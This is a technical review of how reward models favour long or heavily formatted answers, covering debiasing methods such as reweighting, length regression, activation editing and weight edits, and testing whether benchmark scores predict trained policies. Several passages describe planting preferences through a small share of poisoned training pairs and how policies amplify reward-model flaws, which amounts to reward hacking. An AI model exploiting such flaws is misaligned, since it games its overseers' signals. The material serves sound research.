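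The overlap is closest for OffsetBias, whose off-topic method adapts the one used to build GPTInst, the source of 92 Chat Hard pairs. When Park and colleagues trained an LLM judge without the off-topic pairs, its accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4 to 67.2 percent, but its accuracy on human judgments of MT-Bench answers hardly changed (80.5 against 80.1 percent). They attribute the LLMBar drop to the off-topic pairs' similarity to GPTInst. On the edited pairs, OffsetBias-RM preferred lists even more strongly than FsfairX did, which fits this explanation.

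OffsetBias's small loss on Chat is probably not due to chance. FsfairX made two errors on 358 pairs, and the model trained on the OffsetBias data made ten. At most two old errors can have been corrected, so between eight and ten pairs went from right to wrong. A change this lopsided would occur by chance at most about 4% of the time. The model may have learned to score GPT-4's style lower, because GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers in the OffsetBias data. That would hurt its accuracy on RewardBench's easiest Chat subset, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers.

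Park and colleagues acknowledge that their data can introduce a bias in the opposite direction. Results on their own small benchmark were mixed. The reward model rose from 7 to 14 correct out of 17 on length bias, but fell from 11 to 7 out of 12 on "familiar knowledge" bias, a preference for well-known facts or sayings over what the instruction asked for.

RRM's loss on Chat is only four or five pairs, which could easily be chance. Its four-point loss on Reasoning is harder to attribute to chance. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features affect math and code less, but that would explain a missing gain rather than a loss. The original model may have gained points from the layout of the final answer, which separates right from wrong in RewardBench's math pairs. Separate scores for math and code would help check this.

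Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested more directly whether reward models rely on irrelevant cues by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data. They then had the models pick the best of several answers, some of which began with that phrase. The model trained with their method picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

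### Rewriting one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that combines rewritten answers with ties. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The pairs of original and rewritten answers train the reward model to respond to content.

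Rewriting an answer to make it clearer may also make it longer. Crome therefore pairs the original and rewritten answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the difference in length shouldn't affect the score.

A reward model can satisfy ties between irrelevant answers by giving all of them about the same score, and it could still prefer the longer of two relevant answers. RRM uses the same kind of tie, and leaving them out made little difference to the language models trained with RRM.

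Crome raised average RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.4 points over the baselines, with gains of 13.2 points in Safety and 7.2 in Reasoning. If all three figures come from one comparison, the gains in Chat and Chat Hard add up to about one point. OffsetBias and RRM, by contrast, gained the most in Chat Hard. The RewardBench gains don't measure how much length or format bias Crome removed. Wang and colleagues point out that Srivastava and colleagues didn't evaluate Crome on RM-Bench.

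### Changing the weight of existing pairs

Wang and colleagues kept the original preference pairs and changed how much each one counts. They first trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model in the ordinary way and sampled 400 slightly different versions of it. For each training pair, they checked whether the versions with a lower loss on that pair also had a lower loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal or Hard comparisons. The result is the pair's susceptibility,

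χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the loss on one of the RM-Bench splits, ℓ is the loss on the training pair and L is the average training loss. A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on that split.

For the first version of their correction, Wang and colleagues then chose a target of higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Normal and Hard, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. They wanted a higher loss on Easy because a style preference helps there. They calculated the smallest set of changes to the training pairs' weights that should move the losses in these proportions, then trained a new reward model with the new weights. About 5 percent of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, so the new model learned from roughly 3,900 reversed labels.

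The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench before and after this correction, averaged over five training runs.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Math | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should respond | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

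In chat, the correction came closest to working as it should. Easy accuracy fell by 25 points, Hard accuracy rose by 36, and Normal accuracy, measured on matched pairs, barely changed. But Easy and Hard both ended more than 8 points below Normal, so style probably still affected individual pairs, now in both directions. In code, the correction did nothing, so the original style preference remained.

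The collapse on harmless requests came largely from 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method gave these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. Most came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and nearly all of those had prompts that look dangerous but aren't. When Wang and colleagues reset the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1, the loss on Easy fell from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the overall gain on Hard was still 14.6 points.

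A cruder version set the weights from the length difference alone and produced a model with the opposite bias. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose to 72.0 percent and Easy accuracy fell to 46.3 percent. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues didn't tune this version, so weaker weighting might do better.

The weights also raised Hard accuracy on other models in the same family, by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B. On Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Reusing the weights saves a lot of computation, because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

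Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement. RewardBench 2 is a more independent test, though not completely independent, because they consulted it when choosing their targets. The correction in the table lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 1.4 points. The second version did better on RM-Bench, where it avoided the collapse on harmless requests, but it lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points. Overfitting to RM-Bench would produce this pattern.

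## Correcting rewards after training

Retraining a reward model takes computing time and often new data. Several methods instead correct the trained model's scores or slightly change how it calculates them. A developer can apply these methods to almost any published reward model, but some can turn a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones.

### Subtracting the average reward for a length

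Huang and colleagues assume that a reward is the sum of two parts,

r(x) = q(x) + b(length of x),

where q is the quality of the answer and b is a bonus that depends only on its length. Nobody can observe q directly. But if answers of every length are equally good on average, any trend in the average reward as answers get longer must come from the bonus. The method estimates this trend and subtracts it.

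The estimate uses locally weighted regression. For each answer, the method fits a straight line to the rewards of answers with similar lengths, with the most weight on the closest ones, and takes the line's value at that length as the expected reward r̂. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The corrected margin between answers A and B is

[r(A) − r(B)] − [r̂(length of A) − r̂(length of B)].

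Suppose response A has 1,500 characters and a reward of 3.2, and response B has 600 characters and a reward of 2.9. If the expected reward is 2.8 at 1,500 characters and 2.1 at 600, A's extra length accounts for 0.7 points. A's corrected margin is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so B ranks higher.

A simpler and widely used correction is a fixed length penalty, which subtracts the same amount for every character. Huang and colleagues use 0.001 points per character. In the example, A's 900 additional characters lower its score by 0.9 points relative to B's, so B scores 0.6 points higher.

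A fixed penalty doesn't suit all reward models because their scales are very different. If we multiply all the rewards by ten, the regression still picks B, but A now leads by 3 points and the penalty subtracts only 0.9, leaving A ahead. On a scale ten times smaller than the original, the penalty would outweigh almost any difference in quality, and the shorter answer would nearly always win. The penalty also makes a reward model with no length preference favor short answers. For such a model the fitted trend is flat, so the regression changes no rankings.

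### The gain on RewardBench

The often-quoted gain of 3.11 points, averaged over 33 reward models, comes from a variant that applies the fixed penalty before the regression. The regression alone gained 2.93 points. With either variant, four or five models lost accuracy, but none lost much more than a point.

In theory, the two variants should give identical results. The penalty is linear in length, and local linear regression fits any linear function exactly, so the regression should remove the penalty. On AlpacaEval, however, the variants differed much more than this predicts, so the code probably combines the penalty and the regression in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

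Huang and colleagues break down the change by category only for Chat Hard, where the reward models with the strongest length preference gained the most (a correlation of 0.76). This category may account for much of the overall gain. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 90 percent on Chat Hard but only 60 percent on RewardBench as a whole, which implies between 50 and 55 percent on the other categories. A preference for length therefore pushes a reward model toward the wrong answer in about nine in ten Chat Hard pairs. Since Chat Hard makes up a quarter of the total score, a 12-point rise there would be enough to produce the entire average gain.

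The correction helped DPO policies less, with an average gain of about 1.6 points across 46 policies. The fixed penalty had almost no effect on them because their implied rewards are large numbers. A cruder version of the method, which subtracts the plain average reward of answers with similar lengths, lowered Qwen1.5-72B-Chat's score from 71.5 to 49.9.

### When shorter answers are better

The assumption that quality is unrelated to length does not hold on RewardBench, where the shorter answer is right 60 percent of the time. A perfect reward model would therefore give somewhat lower rewards to longer answers, and the regression would remove that pattern as if it were bias.

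Something similar seems to have happened in a later test. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* applied the regression to two reward models and split the RewardBench pairs by which answer was longer. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM had a clear length preference, and the correction worked well for that model.

| Reward model | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | All pairs |
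|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 95.1 → 93.5 | 77.9 → 86.0 | 86.7 → 90.1 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 89.9 → 90.6 | 89.3 → 88.4 | 89.0 → 88.7 |

GRM-Gemma2-2B was about equally accurate on both groups, and the correction moved it slightly towards longer answers. On RM-Bench, where every style has as many correct answers as incorrect ones, the same method pushed the model strongly towards shorter answers. The direction of the correction therefore depends on the set of answers as well as the reward model.

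Huang and colleagues also varied the strength of the correction by multiplying the fitted trend by a constant. A constant of 1 leaves almost no correlation between reward and length. The best average accuracy on RewardBench came at 1.4, when the reward models had started to favour short answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's shorter correct answers, and suggest that users adjust the constant if they know how length relates to quality in their own data. That is sensible advice, but a developer who tuned the constant for accuracy on RewardBench would choose to overcorrect. In a collection where fuller answers are better, the regression would remove reward that those answers deserve.

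### Fitting the correction to the test answers

For the RewardBench results, Huang and colleagues fitted the regression to all 5,970 answers in the benchmark and then corrected the rankings of those same answers. This is much milder than training on the test set, because the regression used lengths and rewards but no labels. It still limits what can be concluded from the gain, because an answer's corrected score depends on the other answers in the benchmark, while an ordinary reward model scores each answer alone. The two kinds of score are therefore not strictly comparable on a leaderboard.

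A developer scoring a single new answer also has to estimate the trend between length and reward from other answers, where the relationship may differ. The 3.11-point gain shows that the correction helps when it is fitted to a large batch of RewardBench answers. Showing that it produces a better reward model would require fitting the trend on separate data and then testing the correction on RewardBench.

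Huang and colleagues found gains with much smaller samples, down to 1 percent of the benchmark, but they again fitted and tested the method on the same answers. Their result shows that the method needs little data, but it doesn't show whether a trend carries over to new prompts.

### Ranking language models and choosing training pairs

Huang and colleagues also used eight length-biased reward models to rank 184 language models by their AlpacaEval answers. Correcting the rewards brought the rankings closer to both GPT-4's length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking and Arena's ranking. With FsfairX, the rank correlation reached 0.975 with GPT-4's ranking and 0.951 with the August 2024 Arena ranking. Some of the agreement with GPT-4's ranking is expected because both rankings adjust for length, so Arena's ordinary ranking is a more independent check.

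The regression also made the rankings harder to manipulate. Huang and colleagues told five language models to be concise or detailed and measured how much their win rates varied, on a normalised scale. Across the eight reward models, the variation was 9 to 12 percent with the regression and 12 to 38 percent with the fixed penalty.

The third experiment used DPO to train language models on the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The table compares training with the original rewards to training with the corrected rewards.

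| Language model and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8 → 51.4 | 2,404 → 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM-Llama3-8B | 41.0 → 50.5 | 2,438 → 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8 → 69.5 | 2,365 → 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM-Llama3-8B | 63.2 → 70.5 | 2,106 → 1,780 |

These gains are large, but they are in the length-controlled win rate, which removes the advantage of long answers. When the CIRM paper repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B and FsfairX, the length-controlled rate rose from 37.8 to 43.1 percent, but the ordinary win rate fell from 49.7 to 47.1 percent. The judge in both cases was GPT-4 Turbo, which tends to rate long answers higher, so the fall doesn't prove that the answers got worse.

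### Changing activations inside the reward model

CIRM corrects for five features at once: length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words that an answer repeats from the prompt. The reward depends on the outputs, or activations, of small units inside the reward model called neurons. CIRM runs 500 RewardBench items through the model to find neurons whose activation rises or falls with one of the features. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces the activations of these neurons with their median values.

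The method replaces the activations m of the neurons associated with style with their medians m*, then compares r(A, m*) with r(B, m*), as if both answers were equally long and equally formatted. This works only to the extent that those neurons encode only style and no other neurons encode it. Most of the selected neurons are in the early layers.

CIRM changed 1.7 percent of the neurons in GRM-Gemma2-2B and less than 0.1 percent in FsfairX. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench after each of the three corrections.

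| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| with fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| with local regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| with CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| with fixed penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| with local regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
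| with CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

CIRM avoided the usual loss on Easy, probably because it left most of the style preference in place. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank by only 2.4 points for GRM and grew slightly for FsfairX. Ordinary accuracy on RewardBench rose by 0.2 and 0.1 points, a difference of three or four pairs.

The preference labels that the two reward models gave to new answers support this reading. With CIRM, the share of pairs in which GRM chose the answer with more exclamation marks fell from 67.6 to 61.9 percent, and the share in which it chose the longer answer fell from 54.9 to 51.7 percent. Its preference for bold text stayed at 65 percent. For FsfairX, none of the five preferences fell by more than half a percentage point, and the preference for bold text rose from 67.1 to 68.3 percent.

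Language models trained on the CIRM labels mostly did slightly better than those trained on the original labels. This was also true with FsfairX, whose measured preferences had hardly changed. Some of those gains are probably due to variation between training runs.

### Removing a direction

*One Bias After Another* (2026) changes the final hidden state, the list of numbers h that a reward model computes for an answer just before turning it into a score. To correct for length, the researchers took many correct solutions to school mathematics problems, each in a short and a long version, and subtracted the average hidden state of the short versions from that of the long ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents verbosity. The correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

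h′ = h − (p · h) p.

If an answer's component along p is 2 and the reward model gives that component a weight of 0.3, the correction lowers the reward by 0.6. The same procedure works for other biases when researchers can write suitable pairs, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12".

The length test compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one of 171 words, then with a version of the correct one lengthened to about 477 words. The table shows how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution higher, before and after the reward correction.

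| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |

The old DeBERTa model favours length so strongly that it appeared 84 percent accurate when the correct solution was the longer one. Without that preference, it can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems. The four newer models favour shorter solutions, and Malik and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 lost 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution became longer. *One Bias After Another* attributes this to training data curated against length bias. Some of the loss could also come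 from errors that a small language model introduced when it wrote the longer versions, since the paper doesn't describe checking for them.

Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points before the correction, and by less than 2 points in every model afterward. The correction also reduced position bias, a preference for options in certain places in a list, though not in every model.

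The reward models were still sycophantic, favouring a user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases on questions they could otherwise get right. Removing a direction for agreement reduced sycophancy in many tests, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 on mathematics questions, useful agreement fell from 96 to 28 percent and harmful agreement rose from 76 to 89 percent.

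The reward models also gave higher rewards to the writing styles of particular language models. For all five, the correlation between reward and how typical the text was of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was between 0.18 and 0.37. The paper doesn't correct for this, because the style signal is mixed with content in ways that a single direction doesn't capture.

Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent with the length correction. *One Bias After Another* concludes that accuracy didn't fall significantly, but its test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard at the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 lost 1.9 points, while the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models lost nothing.

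### Editing the final layer

BiasReducer, by Liu, Miao and colleagues, edits the weights w that turn the hidden state into a reward. This is less different from removing a direction than it sounds. When the final layer is linear, the reward is w · h plus a constant, and

w · ( h − (p · h) p ) = ( w − (w · p) p ) · h,

so removing a direction from the hidden state has exactly the same effect as removing it from the weights. BiasReducer's edit is

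w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C,

where C is the direction associated with an attribute and λ sets the strength. At λ = 1, the new reward no longer varies linearly with the measured attribute. At higher values the preference reverses.

The main innovations are in how the method finds C and chooses edits. Liu, Miao and colleagues train a small auxiliary network that represents each of seven attributes with a single number: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They use measured differences between answers, such as word counts, and for most attributes they also use rewrites that increase or decrease the attribute. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the rewards and combines up to four edits. It uses the answers and their scores but not the labels.

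The table shows the average accuracy of five reward models on three sets of answer pairs. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 human votes in which the losing answer was at least 30 percent longer than the winning one and had at least as much formatting.

| Test | Original | BiasReducer, several edits |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 73.9 |

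Accuracy on RM-Bench Hard rose in every domain. On code, where the reweighted training by Wang and colleagues had made no difference, it rose from 32.4 to 43.7 percent.

But RM-Bench Hard and Arena-StyleConflict contain only opposed pairs, and JudgeBiasBench also gives the distracting feature to the worse answer. A scorer that always chose the shorter answer would get 100 percent on Arena-StyleConflict. The gains therefore show that the edits either weakened or reversed the preference for length and formatting, but not which. Easy and Normal scores on RM-Bench would help, but the paper reports only Hard.

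The choice of λ adds to this concern. For each attribute, BiasReducer picks the λ that changes the rewards the most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 ordinary preference pairs by more than 2 points. It tries values up to 2, so it can go well past the point where the preference disappears. For one Skywork model on Arena-StyleConflict, it chose 1.5 for length. The only information about ordinary accuracy is the 2-point limit, which allows a net loss of about 260 correct pairs.

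Three of the five reward models still chose the longer answer in more than half of the Arena-StyleConflict pairs, but InternLM2-7B-reward's accuracy on these pairs rose from 50.7 to 69.6 percent. InternLM2 may now favour shorter answers, since even the best reward model in PPE agreed with only 66.6 percent of all human votes. The comparison is rough because the votes come from different collections.

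The policies trained with an edited reward model give some evidence that the edit did not create a strong preference for short answers. If it had, we would expect the policy to write less than it did before training. Qwen3-4B wrote 274 words per answer before training, 331 after training with the original Mistral-7B reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. An LLM judge rated the answers from training with the edited model highest for quality, at 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29 for the original reward model, though on only 100 prompts.

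### Overcorrection

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) attribute length bias to the false assumption that people always prefer longer answers. A correction can build in the opposite assumption, that people always prefer shorter ones. With the fixed penalty, GRM-Gemma2-2B chose the longer answer in only 25.7 percent of the training pairs it labelled, down from 54.9 percent. After training on those labels, Gemma 2 9B wrote answers averaging 1,400 characters on AlpacaEval, down from 1,507.

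On RM-Bench, an overcorrected model scores higher on Hard than on Easy. Local regression brought GRM's three scores to within about 3 points of each other, which is close to ideal. But it left FsfairX with 59.6 percent on Easy and 80.1 percent on Hard, a bias towards plainer answers about half as large as the original bias towards fuller ones. FsfairX's overall score stayed at 71.3, and judged by the Hard score alone, the correction would have seemed very successful.

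One cause is that the regression, like ODIN's penalty, pools answers to different prompts. *One Bias After Another* tested this by fitting the regression on one set of prompts and applying it to others, with 64 answers to each. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value, as Huang and colleagues intended. The table shows the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

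| Reward model | AlpacaEval: original | Regression | Direction removed | GSM8K: original | Regression | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
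| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

On AlpacaEval, the regression gave three reward models a new preference for shorter answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it gave four models a preference for longer answers, probably because harder problems need longer solutions and are more often solved incorrectly. Rewards then fall with length across problems, and subtracting that trend gives a bonus to the longest solutions to each problem.

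Best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over the five reward models, fell from 62.1 to 61.2 percent with the regression and rose to 62.8 with the direction removed. Almost all of that rise came from the DeBERTa model, and the other four changed by 0.2 points or less.

A pooled correlation can have the opposite sign from the actual bias. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 lost 25 points when a correct solution became longer, but its rewards on RewardBench 2 have a correlation of 0.37 with length, which suggests a preference for long answers. A developer who relied on the pooled figure would add a length penalty and make the error worse. Pairing a short and a long version of the same correct answer with the same wrong answer avoids this mistake, because an unbiased reward model should be about equally accurate on both pairs.

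## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained model's behaviour

Developers use a reward model's benchmark score mainly to predict how a policy will behave when the reward model trains or steers it. For formatting, researchers can study this link directly by giving a reward model a known formatting preference and checking whether it appears in the policy's answers.

### How a planted preference spreads

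Zhang and colleagues made a reward model prefer bold text and lists by adding biased pairs to its training data. About 500 pairs, or 0.7 percent of the data, raised the win rate for bold text to 88 percent. An even smaller share, 0.14 percent, raised the win rate for lists from 51.0 to 71.5 percent, and ten times as many pairs raised it only to 79.5 percent.

They first used these reward models for best-of-N sampling with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already formats its answers heavily. With the reward model that had both planted preferences, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent as N grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. The reward model without planted pairs also increased both shares, but typically by less. DPO training also increased bold text and lists under all four reward models they tried.

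To compare training methods, Zhang and colleagues switched to a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text and trained it with the reward model that favoured both features. The table shows the percentage of answers with each feature, along with two measures of ability.

| Policy | Bold text | Lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
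| DPO, one round | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

In one-round (offline) DPO, the starting model writes five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the policy trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Three-round (iterative) DPO splits the same number of prompts into batches of 20,000, and the updated policy writes the answers for the next batch. After the first batch, the iterative policy used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after all the prompts. The increase in formatting in later rounds therefore came from the updated policy's new answers rather than from more data.

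A rough calculation shows why new answers matter. If 0.4 percent of answers have bold text, only about 2 percent of prompts have a bold answer among the five, so DPO has few chances to reward bold text. Once the share reaches 4.2 percent, up to 19 percent of prompts have one. The reward model can then pick bold answers much more often, and the next policy generates more of them. PPO works similarly because the policy keeps generating new answers during training.

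The training methods also differed in how far they let the policy drift. Three-round DPO measured drift from the latest policy instead of the original one, so the total change could be larger. Some of the extra formatting may come from this looser limit.

A large effect can also occur without planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues list a published model that other developers trained from the same starting point with iterative DPO and an ordinary reward model. It used bold text in 41.5 percent of its answers, more than any of the policies in the table. The rising AlpacaEval scores also call for some caution, because the judge is a version of GPT-4, which strongly favours bold text, and length control doesn't correct for that preference.

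### Testing benchmarks against trained policies

The bold-text experiment shows that a policy can pick up a reward model's preferences, but it does not show whether a benchmark score predicts how good the policy will be. Researchers have tested the latter by using many reward models in the same way and correlating their benchmark scores with the results.

| Benchmark | Reward models | Use | Outcome | Correlation with benchmark |
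|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 4 | PPO | Maths, code and safety tests | 0.55 |
| PPE | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests of ability | 0.87 |

The correlations aren't directly comparable because the outcomes and the ranges of reward models differ.

To test RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues used four reward models with different training data and the policies trained with them. The correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy performance was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). These p-values fit 12 data points, so each policy probably counts three times, once each for maths, code and safety. Even if all 12 points were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be −0.04 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, which overlap too much to establish which benchmark predicts better.

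Liu and colleagues used RM-Bench's Hard accuracy for maths and safety but its Normal accuracy for code, reasoning that answers to coding questions tend to share a style. This is a sensible reason, but the choice of score could affect a correlation based on so few models.

A second test on the same four policies measures the effect of style more directly. Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic chat benchmark, can score a policy with or without controls for length and markdown. The controls lowered a policy's score less when its reward model had higher Hard accuracy in chat. This suggests that a reward model's resistance to style carries over to the policy, but with only four policies, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24.

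In PPE, Frick and colleagues trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer that a reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and an answer at a randomly drawn lower rank became the rejected one. The drawn ranks were the same for every reward model, so the training sets differed only in how the reward models had ordered the answers. After DPO training, the nine models and three unmodified Llama models competed anonymously on Arena for six days in September 2024 and received 12,190 human votes.

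The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. That gap corresponds to winning about 55 percent of comparisons against the starting model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error.

Accuracy on individual human votes predicted the policies' scores best. Agreement with the overall ranking of language models had almost no predictive value. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 language models almost perfectly but agreed with only 56.6 percent of individual votes, and the policy trained with it scored 1173. This makes sense for DPO, where the reward model only has to compare answers from a single model. Among the tests with checkable answers, mathematics was the best predictor.

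Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. But they compared many metrics on only nine policies, so the best metric's correlation is probably an overestimate. Even without this bias, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 would be about 0.22 to 0.95.

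The evidence may also be circular, because Arena votes supplied both the best predictor and the final result. A reward model that favoured longer responses, as the voters did, could do well on both. When Frick and colleagues applied style control to the final votes, the correlations with human-vote accuracy fell slightly and those with the checkable tests didn't change, so a shared preference for style explains only a small part of the result.

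RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes, but this doesn't show that improving a reward model's RewardBench score makes its policy worse. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models with high scores, which left little variation in the scores to correlate with the votes. With nine policies, a correlation also has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant.

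**RewardBench 2.** Malik and colleagues ran the largest test, in which 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers by Tülu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The benchmark's factuality score predicted the results best, and its maths score predicted maths and code results particularly well. The correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and test results may depend on using a fairly weak language model. They also tried stronger language models, but these gave so many correct answers that picking among them was a less informative test of the reward model.

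They then trained the same language model with PPO, using 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. The table shows seven of the 17 results.

| Reward model's starting model and preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
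| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu, one pass | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the first row has the highest benchmark score and the highest best-of-16 result, but PPO with it barely improved the policy. Only reward models trained on reversed labels gave worse PPO results. Among the nine reward models that came from the Tülu family and had seen Tülu data, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7 but PPO results were all about 60, so choosing the model with the highest score would not have helped.

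The choice of reward models in a study can reverse the sign of the correlation. Across all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results have a correlation of 0.72. Without the three trained on reversed labels, the correlation is −0.72. Very bad reward models score low on the benchmark, but among the rest, those built on Llama score highest, and they suited this policy badly. Something similar could explain PPE's negative correlation for RewardBench.

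Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same model family, and that the reward model should be trained on prompts like those used in PPO. They found the same pattern with scores on RM-Bench, PPE and the first RewardBench. But every PPO run started from the same Tülu policy. A useful test would be to start from a Llama policy, which should do better with the Llama-based reward models if the match itself matters.

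### Errors that a policy can find

The reward models in these experiments differ in many ways at once. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) simplified the differences in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* by training ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it.

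The outcome was the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved:

(Q(trained on the copy) − Q(untrained)) / (Q(trained on the standard) − Q(untrained)),

where Q is a policy's average reward under the standard. If the untrained policy scores 2, training on the standard raises it to 6 and training on the copy raises it to 4, the share is one half.

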